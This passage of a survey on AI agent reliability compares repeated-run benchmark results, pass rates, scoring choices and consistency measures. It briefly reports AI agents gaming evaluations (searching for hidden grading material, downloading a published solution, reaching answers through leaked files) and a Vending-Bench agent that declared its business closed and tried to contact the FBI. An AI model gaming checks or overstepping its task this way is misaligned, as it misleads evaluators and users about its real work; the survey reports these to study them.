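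| | pass@1 | Tasks passed on all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are real examples of the predictable and erratic agents described earlier. Their averages are almost equal, but GPT-5.4 gave mixed results on more than twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more sharply. On this evidence, GPT-5.4 is an unstable high scorer. It had the second-highest average of the 18 models tested, but GPT-6 Astra, which averaged seven points lower, passed all 20 runs on 103 more tasks.

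Kimi-K3 would still be the better choice where someone can safely discard failed attempts, because it failed every attempt on 31 tasks, compared with 147 for Astra.

Faults outside the agent can also prevent a perfect record over 20 runs. Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs, although their software retries some of them first. Of 9,157 sampled conversations, 63 (about 0.7%) had technical errors. If every run had that chance of an error, a flawless agent would still miss a perfect record on about 13% of tasks.

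The simulated user is another possible source of instability. GPT-5.4-mini plays the user in every run, but its wording varies and it sometimes invents facts. Two language models searched a sample of its replies for unsupported or contradictory statements. They flagged 10.4% of the replies to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers checked a selection from all the models' conversations and confirmed only about half of the flags.

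Invented facts might have kept GPT-5.4 from a perfect record on some tasks, but they cannot explain most of its mixed results. The 1,000 sampled conversations contained 53 flagged replies, while GPT-5.4 failed about 39% of its runs on the 334 tasks with mixed results.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed a record, ended the conversation normally and received no explicit error from its last tool call. Someone who saw only the conversation and the final tool response could easily have taken these runs for successes. An erratic agent is more dangerous when failures are this hard to notice, because its earlier successes on a task give people no reason to expect a failure, and they may not notice one when it happens.

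### Why time horizons don't measure stability

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports an agent's performance as a time horizon, with task length measured by how long a skilled person takes. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR expects it to succeed four times in five. The gap between the two doesn't measure run-to-run stability, although a large gap can look like a sign of unreliability.

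METR derives both horizons from a logistic curve fitted to results on tasks of many lengths. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the expected success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. The ratio between the horizons depends only on β.

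The curve combines differences between tasks with differences between runs. Suppose two agents both have an 80% horizon of one hour, but on one-hour tasks one behaves like the predictable agent described earlier and the other like the erratic one. If their average success rates also match at every other task length, they have the same curve and horizons, even though only the erratic agent's results on one-hour tasks vary from run to run.

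Even a perfectly repeatable agent can have a very wide gap. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. If the agent always solves the easier one and never the harder one, its average success rate will decline gradually as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon still helps a user who wants to choose shorter, safer tasks.

### What a pass mark leaves out

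Pass/fail scoring gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure. In one ShellBench task, the agent must find a restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and safely eat at. The user asks for a short note naming the files behind the decision on budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent didn't name all the required files. Koc and colleagues point out that these runs got the same grade as one recommending a closed restaurant.

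The omission was a fault, since the user had asked for the files. But requiring an agent to meet every criterion can make small variations look like instability. If an agent meets each of eight criteria on 95% of runs, independently, it will pass 66% of its runs and will pass all three runs in a set only 29% of the time, even though its work might hardly change from run to run. On the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only the source-naming criterion in eight of nine runs in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw.

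Pass-or-fail scoring also hides how severe a failure is. In another ShellBench task, 214 of 531 runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect freight payment, which could cost a company money, but this counts the same as a missing file name. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues found that 43% of failed runs left something extra in the database and 25% left out something required, and some did both. An unwanted refund and an unsent notification each count as one failure, although only the refund pays out money by mistake.

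Koc and colleagues recover part of this information by labeling each criterion as correctness or safety. About 10% of the runs that met every correctness criterion still broke a safety criterion. Gemini 4 Carbon's success rate was less than four points below Astra's, but it broke a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs, compared with 9.4% for Astra. Part of that difference came from runs in which Gemini left no files. The safety label doesn't measure harm, because an answer can break some safety criteria just by omitting a point. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how serious each failure was.

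Passing runs can differ just as much. On 477 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks, nobody grades the agent's final message, so an agent could issue a refund correctly, tell the customer it had refused, and still pass. Yao and colleagues note that a τ-bench agent can pass after returning an item without the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires. A clear and complete answer scores the same as a clumsy one if both pass, so an agent whose successful work varies widely in quality can still have a perfect pass^k.

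## Repeated tests with graded scores

A graded test gives each run a number, such as a profit, a speed-up or the share of checks passed, so an evaluator can plot the median and the spread without first choosing a pass mark. Few studies do so, and most report only the mean of three to five runs. Studies also differ in how they score failed runs, which affects how unstable an agent appears.

### High averages from agents that sometimes collapse

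Krishnamurthy and colleagues are an exception because they report medians. In 2024 they tested whether language models explore their options before settling on one. In the main experiment, GPT-4 chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button gave a point with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The model received only the results of its own choices, so it had to try every button often enough to find the best one and then keep pressing it.

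A run has a suffix failure if it never chooses the best button after a given round. For their summary figure, the researchers use the halfway point and count the runs that never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds. Such a run is unlikely to recover with more rounds, because the model gets no new evidence about a button it doesn't press.

| | Median reward | Runs with a suffix failure | Number of runs |
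|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 10 |
| GPT-4, prompt with a hint, summarised results and step-by-step reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 10 |
| UCB algorithm | 0.55 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Greedy algorithm | 0.40 | 48% | 1,000 |

On the reward scale, 0 is the expected result of always pressing a worse button and 1 is the expected result of always pressing the best one. UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard algorithm that favours buttons that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried. The greedy algorithm always presses the button with the highest average reward so far.

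GPT-4 with the basic prompt has a higher median reward than UCB, but a smaller share of its runs avoid a suffix failure. Neither dominates the other when the two measures are plotted together, which looks like a trade-off between performance and reliability.

However, the evidence for GPT-4's higher median is weak. Medians of 0.70 and 0.55 correspond to 54 and 51 points over 100 rounds, and luck alone typically moves one run's total by about five points. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count suffix failures because rewards at this scale are too noisy to separate good methods from bad ones.

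The short game also favours a player that commits early. UCB spends many rounds testing the worse buttons and needs a longer game to benefit from the results. In games of 200 rounds, its median reward rose to 0.70, and it then dominated a GPT-4 configuration that had a median of 0.65 and suffix failures in 12% of 40 runs. In 20 runs of the basic prompt over 500 rounds, this time at temperature 0, more than 60% chose the best button only a few times, and the average reward was far below UCB's.

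The median doesn't show these failures because the runs fall into two groups. Some happen to settle on the best button almost at once, and others hardly ever press it.

Means can hide the same split. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus unsold stock at cost. Each model made five runs, and the results table gives the mean and worst scores but not the median.

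Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476, less than the $500 it started with. It increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Those three must have averaged at least $3,360, so the mean combines large profits with losses. The median run was one of the profitable ones, so the median alone would not reveal the other two. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged only $907 but increased its net worth in four of its five runs. If success means ending with more than $500, both models are on the frontier, although their success counts differ by only one run.

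Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent tried to stock the machine with orders that had not yet arrived. When this failed, it emailed several urgent notices and declared the business closed. The daily fee continued, and the agent then tried to contact the FBI.

Backlund and Petersson compare the models with a person, who finished a single five-hour session with a net worth of $844. Their table lists that result as both the human mean and the human minimum, which puts the person ahead of every model on worst-run performance. But they acknowledge that the person had only one run, while each model had five and so had more chances to do badly. They expect people to vary less than the models, which is plausible, but one session cannot show it. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and minimum are also identical, for both net worth and units sold, as they would be if only one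 run had counted.

A complete collapse also lowers an agent's worst-run figure only slightly, because an agent that stops trading keeps most of its starting money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in at least one run, yet its worst result was better than GPT-4o mini's $420.50, even though GPT-4o mini sold at least 65 items in every run.

### Nine configurations on one plot

MicroPerf-Bench has enough configurations to show how the choice of measure changes the frontier. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, created its 65 test cases by adding design faults that slow down seven applications, each made up of services that call one another over a network. The agent has two hours to make each test case faster.

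Let L_D be the average response time with the faults, L_R the time without them, and L_O the time after the agent's changes. The score is the percentage of the lost speed that the agent recovers:

S = 100 × (L_D − L_O) / (L_D − L_R)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 100 count as 100. A run also scores 0 if the changed application doesn't build, fails its tests, or gains speed by switching off safeguards such as logging or security checks.

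The researchers combined three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) with three harnesses and ran each combination three times on every case. They report mean scores. A median over all the runs would be of little use, because 982 of the 1,755 runs scored 0. The median would also be 0 for six of the nine configurations.

| Harness and model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Flaky cases | Best of three | Runs above 0 |
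|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GLM | 42.0 | 5.3 | 41.5% | 60.6 | 53.3% |
| OpenCode, GLM | 40.2 | 5.9 | 49.2% | 65.9 | 50.8% |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 39.4 | 1.3 | 23.1% | 51.7 | 45.6% |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 39.2 | 1.5 | 35.4% | 61.6 | 53.3% |
| Claude Code, GLM | 38.3 | 1.0 | 32.3% | 51.1 | 47.2% |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 31.8 | 5.0 | 50.8% | 52.2 | 39.5% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek | 29.8 | 1.6 | 38.5% | 47.2 | 37.9% |
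| OpenCode, DeepSeek | 29.4 | 2.5 | 44.6% | 51.8 | 36.9% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek | 23.4 | 3.7 | 40.0% | 41.5 | 31.8% |

The standard deviation is calculated from the three totals for the whole test. A case is flaky if the same configuration scored 0 on it in at least one run and above 0 in at least one other. Best of three is the average of the highest scores on each case.

If the axes are the mean and the standard deviation, the frontier consists of OpenHands with GLM, Claude Code with Qwen, and Claude Code with GLM. If the share of flaky cases replaces the standard deviation, Claude Code with GLM is no longer on the frontier because Claude Code with Qwen is better on both measures. The other six configurations are dominated on either pair of axes.

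OpenCode with GLM is the clearest unstable high scorer. It has the second-highest mean, but its total varied the most and nearly half its cases were flaky. It scored 46.6, 34.8 and 39.3 in its three runs, ranking first of the nine configurations in the first round and fifth in the second. Even OpenHands with GLM, which has the highest mean, came sixth in the third round.

An agent's total score can stay steady while its results on individual cases vary between runs. Claude Code with GLM had the lowest standard deviation, 1.0, but about a third of its cases were flaky. As in ShellBench, gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others.

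Like the measures of spread discussed earlier, the share of flaky cases makes an agent look more reliable when it fails consistently, which helps Claude Code with Qwen. The counts in the table imply that it scored 0 on all three runs for at least 26 of the 65 cases, while OpenHands with GLM did so for at most 21. Claude Code with Qwen scored above 0 on all three runs for between 20 and 24 cases, and OpenHands with GLM for between 17 and 25. Because these ranges overlap, the published summary doesn't show which agent is more reliable on this stricter test.

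If reliability is instead measured as the share of runs that scored above 0, OpenHands with GLM dominates all eight others. The apparent trade-off between a higher mean and steadier results therefore depends on counting repeated failure as stability.

The best-of-three score matters to users who can check the work, which is fairly easy here because they can test each version and measure its response time. A user who can run three attempts and keep the best would do better with OpenCode and GLM, at 65.9, than with Claude Code and Qwen, at 51.7. If the user had to accept the first attempt, choosing OpenCode and GLM would gain less than a point on average and bring much more variation.

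Measurement error explains little of the flakiness. Among runs that scored above 0, the median improvement in response time was 62.8%, and only 1.2% of them improved it by less than 1%. The differences come from what the agent changes. In one application, every request had to wait for a shared lock while the software made five separate reads from a cache. On one run, Claude Code with DeepSeek noticed the reads but left them alone, and it scored 0. On another run, it changed that part of the code and scored 100.

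### The best and worst of three attempts

Meng and colleagues ran four models three times on DataClawEval's data-engineering tasks. They report the average best and average worst scores, including the 70.5 and 43.7 given earlier for Hy3. The table below adds each model's average from their main results, which come from one run per task. The share of tasks with mixed results is pass@3 minus pass^3.

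| | Average, one run per task | Gap between best and worst of three | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7 | 12.6 | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.0 | 15.9 | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.6 | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| Hy3 | 66.0 | 26.8 | 26.5% |

The average scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash differ by less than a point, but DeepSeek V4 Flash had mixed results on about twice as many tasks. Meng and colleagues describe both DeepSeek models as having competitive best scores with noticeably larger swings. Hy3 is the most extreme case, solving 75.5% of the tasks at least once but only 49.0% all three times. Judged by its best runs, it would look as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro on an ordinary run.

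Part of the gap between the best and worst scores may not matter to a user. On most tasks, 70% of the score depends on the data the agent produces and 30% on how it worked, including whether it inspected the source tables and checked its output. An agent that delivers the same correct table twice can therefore get two different scores. This is why the share of mixed results is useful alongside the gap, although that share depends on the score the researchers chose as the threshold for solving a task.

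A fixed program marks each task, so the grader adds no variation. To test a language model as the grader instead, Meng and colleagues had GLM 5.2 grade the same set of outputs three times. Its scores for the same output had an average standard deviation of 6.35 points. Among any three scores, the gap between highest and lowest is at least 1.73 times the standard deviation, so the grader alone would create an average gap of at least 11 points, almost as large as the whole gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro graded more consistently, with an average standard deviation of 1.99 points.

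Best-of-three scores are even further from ordinary results when the work is hard. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) has five tasks built from recent machine-learning papers. For each task, the agent gets the paper's data, its evaluation code and the earlier methods used for comparison, but not the paper's own method, and must invent something that beats the earlier methods. An agent using GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with each run limited to 12 hours and $10.

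Only one of the 15 runs, three on each of five tasks, beat the strongest earlier published method, so the median run did not beat it on any task. Averaged over the tasks, the agent's mean score was 39% of that method's score, and its best score from three runs was 76%.

The successful run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, beat the earlier method on only one of the task's two quality measures. It scored 0.589 on the first measure, against 0.448 for the earlier method and 0.463 for the published one. On the second it scored 0.525, below both the earlier method (0.573) and the published one (0.602). The reported improvement of 11.5% is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss relative to the earlier method. The agent's mean on the first measure was 0.329, so both of its other runs must have scored below the earlier method on that measure.

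Garikaparthi and colleagues describe these results as a gap between capability and reliability, which fits the time-series task. On the other four tasks, even the best of three runs did not count as an improvement, which suggests that the agent lacked ability as well as consistency. One success in 15 runs is also too little data to estimate a success rate with any precision.

The results table gives means and standard deviations but no medians, and some failed runs evidently count as 0. On a task about splitting scientific text into tokens, the agent's best run scored 41.85 and the mean of its three runs was 13.95, exactly a third of that, so the other two runs must have counted as 0 and the median was also 0.

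### Partial credit and finished work

A high average can also come from work that is nearly finished. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations on 12 computer-administration tasks, such as restoring a crashed database or replacing a failed part of a storage system. Each configuration attempted each task three times, for 36 attempts in all. Ten tasks are scored by the weighted share of checks that the repaired system passes, and the other two are pass or fail.

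Gao and colleagues report means and treat failed runs more strictly than most tests do. If an agent runs out of time, the checks still run on whatever it has left. If it damages the system so badly that the checks cannot run, the attempt scores 0. The researchers repeat an attempt only when the set-up fails before the agent starts.

Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, had the highest mean score, 89.2%. It completed 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly. Of the other eight, five scored at least half marks and three scored less. Those eight must therefore have averaged about 51%.

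Gao and colleagues call the difference between the two percentages a reliability gap, but most of it is not run-to-run instability. Claude Fable 5 completed ten of the 12 tasks perfectly at least once and fell short on only two of its 30 attempts at them. Its other six imperfect attempts were on the two remaining tasks. In this respect it resembles the predictable agent described earlier. Kimi K2.7 Code was less steady, falling short on seven of its 27 attempts at the nine tasks it completed perfectly at least once.

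Much of the credit that agents missed was for cleaning up after a repair. Across all configurations, they passed 91.5% of checks that the system worked again and 80.9% of checks that the repair would last, for example through a restart. They passed only 38.9% of clean-up checks, which all came from two tasks. One task involved mismatched security keys at a research computing centre. The agent had to restore access to the data and remove a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only one of 54 attempts removed the marker. Users would have found the service working, but the centre's staff would still have had an open incident to deal with.

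The ranking of two agents can depend on how much partial credit counts. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher mean score than Kimi K3, 80.2% against 77.3%, but fewer perfect attempts, 23 against 24. If attempts with at least half marks count as successes, Claude Opus 4.8 leads by 31 to 28.

A median score would hide these differences. Thirteen of the 18 configurations were perfect on more than half of their 36 attempts, so each would have a median of 100%, even though their rates of perfect completion ranged from 52.8% to 77.8%.

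The scores may not measure ability accurately, because agents in at least eight configurations looked for the hidden grading material, mostly on the database-recovery task. One of them twice downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues disclose this but leave the scores unchanged. They found no such behaviour by Claude Fable 5 in their review.

### The score for a failed run

DataClawEval shows how much a model's position on the plot can depend on how failed runs are scored. In the main results, a run that reached its time limit without producing the required file scored 0. This happened in 79 of 1,600 runs, including 22 by GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 averaged 68.8 with those zeros included, which ranked it eleventh of 16 models, and 82.1 without them, the highest average of any model.

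Most of GLM 5.2's scores are near the top of the scale, with a separate cluster at 0, so a median over tasks would also rank it highly. Each task had only one run, so the results don't show whether GLM 5.2 would time out on the same tasks again. A user who needed the data by a deadline would still have gone without it in about a fifth of cases.

Meng and colleagues also examined the 292 runs that scored below 50. In 102 of them, the agent finished normally but wrote a table containing wrong results, which is harder to notice than a time-out.

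A score of 0 can also be too high. In the MicroPerf-Bench case with the shared lock, the run that left the cache reads alone raised the average response time from 4,261 to 5,952 milliseconds, yet it scored 0, the same as a run that changed nothing. Of the 982 zeros, 478 came from valid changes that brought no gain in speed, while others came from applications that no longer worked or would not start. An owner who could restore the old version might treat these outcomes alike, but one whose agent put its changes straight into service would not. For that second owner, the mean and the spread both understate the damage.

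The plots in *Agents of Discovery* leave out GPT-4o's 11 failures in 16 runs. If failed runs rank below all completed ones, GPT-4o's median result is a failure, however good the other five runs were. GPT-5 had no failed runs, so its median would not change.

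## Comparisons across models: does reliability rise with performance?

Newer models generally get higher average scores, but comparisons so far are mixed on whether higher scores come with greater reliability. On ComtradeBench, Claude Fable 5 had the highest mean score, and its worst run beat every other model's worst run. In Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4 averaged seven points more than GPT-6 Astra but passed all 20 runs on far fewer tasks. Comparing a single pair of models can't settle the question, because it is easy to find a pair that supports either answer.

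Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models and argue that reliability has improved much less than accuracy and will not automatically follow from it. Two other studies from 2026, one on reproducing scientific results and one on diagnosing faults in web services, found that the more accurate agents were also more consistent. None of the three claims that reliability normally falls as performance rises. They disagree about whether developers get reliability as a by-product of accuracy or have to pursue it separately.

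### Fifteen models on two tests

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Each model attempted two sets of tasks. The first is the validation portion of GAIA, 165 questions that people find simple in principle but that take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. An answer counts as correct only if it matches a short reference answer. The second set is the airline part of τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

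Every model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. They left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on their default settings. They acknowledge that a temperature of 0 may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

For some further runs, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and missing capitals but the same meaning. In others, the tools returned the same information in a different format, such as "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number" and 2:00 PM instead of 14:00.

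A third set of runs added technical faults, such as time-outs and server errors, to 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, and returns an error to the agent only if all three retries fail. The agent would therefore see an error on about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), which makes the test gentler than the 20% figure suggests.

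After each run, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of the run for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

### Four dimensions and one score

From these runs, Rabanser and colleagues calculate twelve measures, each between 0 and 1, and group them into four dimensions.

Consistency has three equally weighted parts. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail. Trajectory consistency compares how often the agent uses each type of action, and in what order, between runs. Resource consistency depends on how much the cost, time and number of calls vary relative to their averages.

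Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The researchers average this ratio over rewritten instructions, technical faults and changed tool formats.

Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. If c is the agent's confidence on a task, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². That average is the Brier score, which statisticians also use to judge weather forecasts.

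Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the breaches are:

safety = 1 − (probability of a breach × average severity of a breach)

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious breaches are rare, so an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would score 0.99 for safety, and including a score that high would raise most agents' overall score. The researchers recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

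In *New Paper*, an essay about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the choice of dimensions and measures is partly subjective. They settled the list of measures before running the experiments to keep their expectations from influencing the choice.

### How outcome consistency works

Of the twelve measures, outcome consistency is the closest to run-to-run stability. For a task that an agent passes with probability p, the variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum gives 4p(1 − p), which runs from 0 for an agent that always gets the same result to 1 for an agent whose results are like coin tosses. Outcome consistency is one minus this quantity:

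1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The evaluator estimates p on each task from the five runs and averages the resulting scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

The two agents both average 80%, but the predictable one scores 1.0 for reliability and the erratic one scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

With only five runs, agents look more consistent than they are, because all five runs agree on some tasks by chance. This adds 4p(1 − p)/5 to the expected score. The erratic agent would therefore average about 0.49 rather than 0.36, and an agent that passed or failed at random would average 0.2 rather than 0.

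An agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1.0 for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept this because they want to measure consistency separately from accuracy, which they also report. They argue that a fixed set of failures is easier to manage than unpredictable ones. This applies to an agent that succeeds on a useful set of tasks, but when an agent fails almost every task, a high score shows little more than that its failures are repeatable.

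The first preprint used a different formula. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard for the study, that formula divided the variance by the largest value possible at the observed success rate, rather than by 0.25. It also used the sample variance, which estimates the spread of a wider population and is larger by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results. The formula subtracted this ratio from 1 and replaced negative results with 0, so all of these tasks scored 0.

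Under the old formula, a task passed four times out of five scored the same as one passed three times out of five, and the measure was just the share of tasks with unanimous results. Four readers independently reported the mistake. The essay's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency comes from that formula, so it is not comparable with the current scores, which run from 0.55 to 0.87.

### What the newer models improved

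Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. The table lists seven of the dashboard's 15 agents in order of accuracy.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
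| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Accuracy and overall reliability clearly rise together, but the gains in reliability are small. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between the two is 0.92, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a rising line. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises by 63 points and overall reliability by only 0.16.

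Comparing those two numbers directly exaggerates the gap, however, because even an agent that fails five runs out of six scores 0.69 for reliability. Reliability still lags when performance and reliability are each measured by their distance from a perfect score. The failure rate falls by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the shortfall in reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

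Most of the rise in overall reliability comes from predictability, which accounts for about three-quarters of the slope. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent improves its score just by failing less. But a weak agent can still score well. One that succeeded on 17% of tasks and always stated a confidence of 17% would score 0.86, while the least accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.43. Rabanser and colleagues found that the average confidence of newer models, especially Claude models, is much closer to their average success rate than it was for older models. On GAIA, though, newer models are no better than older ones at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some are worse.

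Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the two tests may differ because τ-bench is a closed simulation with a small set of tools, while a GAIA agent searches the open web, where a slightly different first query can lead to different pages. They say that the difficulty of the tasks or the way they ran the tests may also contribute.

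Faults in a test can affect accuracy and consistency differently. Before producing the final results, the Princeton team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in the working directory or copies of the test online, and blocked both. The team also found that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Such a fault lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, because the agent fails those tasks every time. Wrong answer keys have the same effect. Rabanser and colleagues compared the 26 sound τ-bench tasks with the original 50 and found that agents were much more accurate on the smaller set. Predictability and safety also improved in almost all cases, but consistency did not reliably improve.

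Larger models were generally safer and more robust, and gave more accurate confidence estimates, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another explanation is that the measure counts failing the same task every time as consistent. Smaller models also tend to be less accurate, so part of their consistency may come from repeated failure. The least accurate agent on the dashboard has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15.

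Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though here too the gain in reliability was smaller than the gain in accuracy. On τ-bench, they were not significantly more consistent.

The study uses one harness for each test, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that another harness could give a quite different reliability profile. The τ-bench figures also come from only 26 tasks. If one task changes from five passes to four, outcome consistency falls by about 0.025, so a difference of a few hundredths between two models may be due to a couple of runs.

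### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

A sceptic might say that measuring reliability separately is a waste of effort and that developers should simply keep raising accuracy, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Such a model can also state full confidence every time without being wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at 100% accuracy but point out that agents are far from that level on realistic tasks. They expect even the best agents to keep failing a fair share of tests, because researchers will design harder ones as models improve. Below 100% accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are.

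The closer an agent's accuracy is to 100%, the less inconsistent it can be. An agent with an average success rate of m has an outcome consistency of at least (2m − 1)², the value it would have if every task were equally hard for it. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

The dashboard fits this pattern. Three agents with accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8% have outcome consistencies of 0.67, 0.55 and 0.73, while the four agents with accuracies from 74.6% to 80.0% range only from 0.81 to 0.87. A separate measure of consistency therefore adds a good deal of information at middling accuracy and less near the top, though the contrast between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 in Thinkingbox shows that it still adds some there.

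An agent that is 99% accurate may not be accurate enough. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues consider whether users could tolerate a completely unpredictable 1% failure rate. For autonomous work where mistakes have serious consequences, they think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

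They also raise an objection to their own claim of slow progress. If the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This expectation is a judgement rather than a result, and they say future results will show whether it holds.

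### More accurate and more consistent

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied several of the Princeton measures to CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Six of the researchers, including Rabanser, also worked on the Princeton study, so any difference between the two studies' conclusions is not a dispute between rival teams.

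The researchers first corrected the test. Of the original 45 tasks, they found 15 with errors and 20 that an agent could answer without reproducing anything, for example by reading a figure already in the files. The corrected version has 39 tasks. Five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, then ran each task five times in Codex. The more accurate agents were also more consistent in their outcomes and in the number of tokens they used, and the most accurate agent was the most consistent in both.

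Nadgir and colleagues describe this as a finding from a small sample, which consisted of five agents from one company. They also used an older version of the harness, Codex, for GPT-5.1 alone, because that model was about 40% more accurate in it than in the newer version.

The agents' average pass rate was also near the maximum, at 93%, and outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.74 at that rate. In a separate set of single runs on the same tasks, the five models' accuracies ranged from 84.6% to 97.4%. If the repeated runs had covered the same range, the lowest possible consistency would have risen from 0.48 for the least accurate agent to 0.90 for the most accurate. Some upward trend was therefore unavoidable, and the study can't show how much of the trend went beyond the unavoidable part.

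High accuracy did not come with good predictability. The agents passed 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and none was better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Their confidence fell as they hit more errors while running commands, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. An agent that passed 93% of its runs and always reported 32% confidence would score 0.56 for predictability, well below several less accurate agents on the Princeton dashboard.

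*Free to Look, Free to Reason* provides stronger evidence that a better model can be steadier. Its agents investigate failures in web applications made up of many connected services. They receive records from before and during an incident and must name the component that caused it. There are 90 cases, and a random guess would be right about 3% of the time in the median case.

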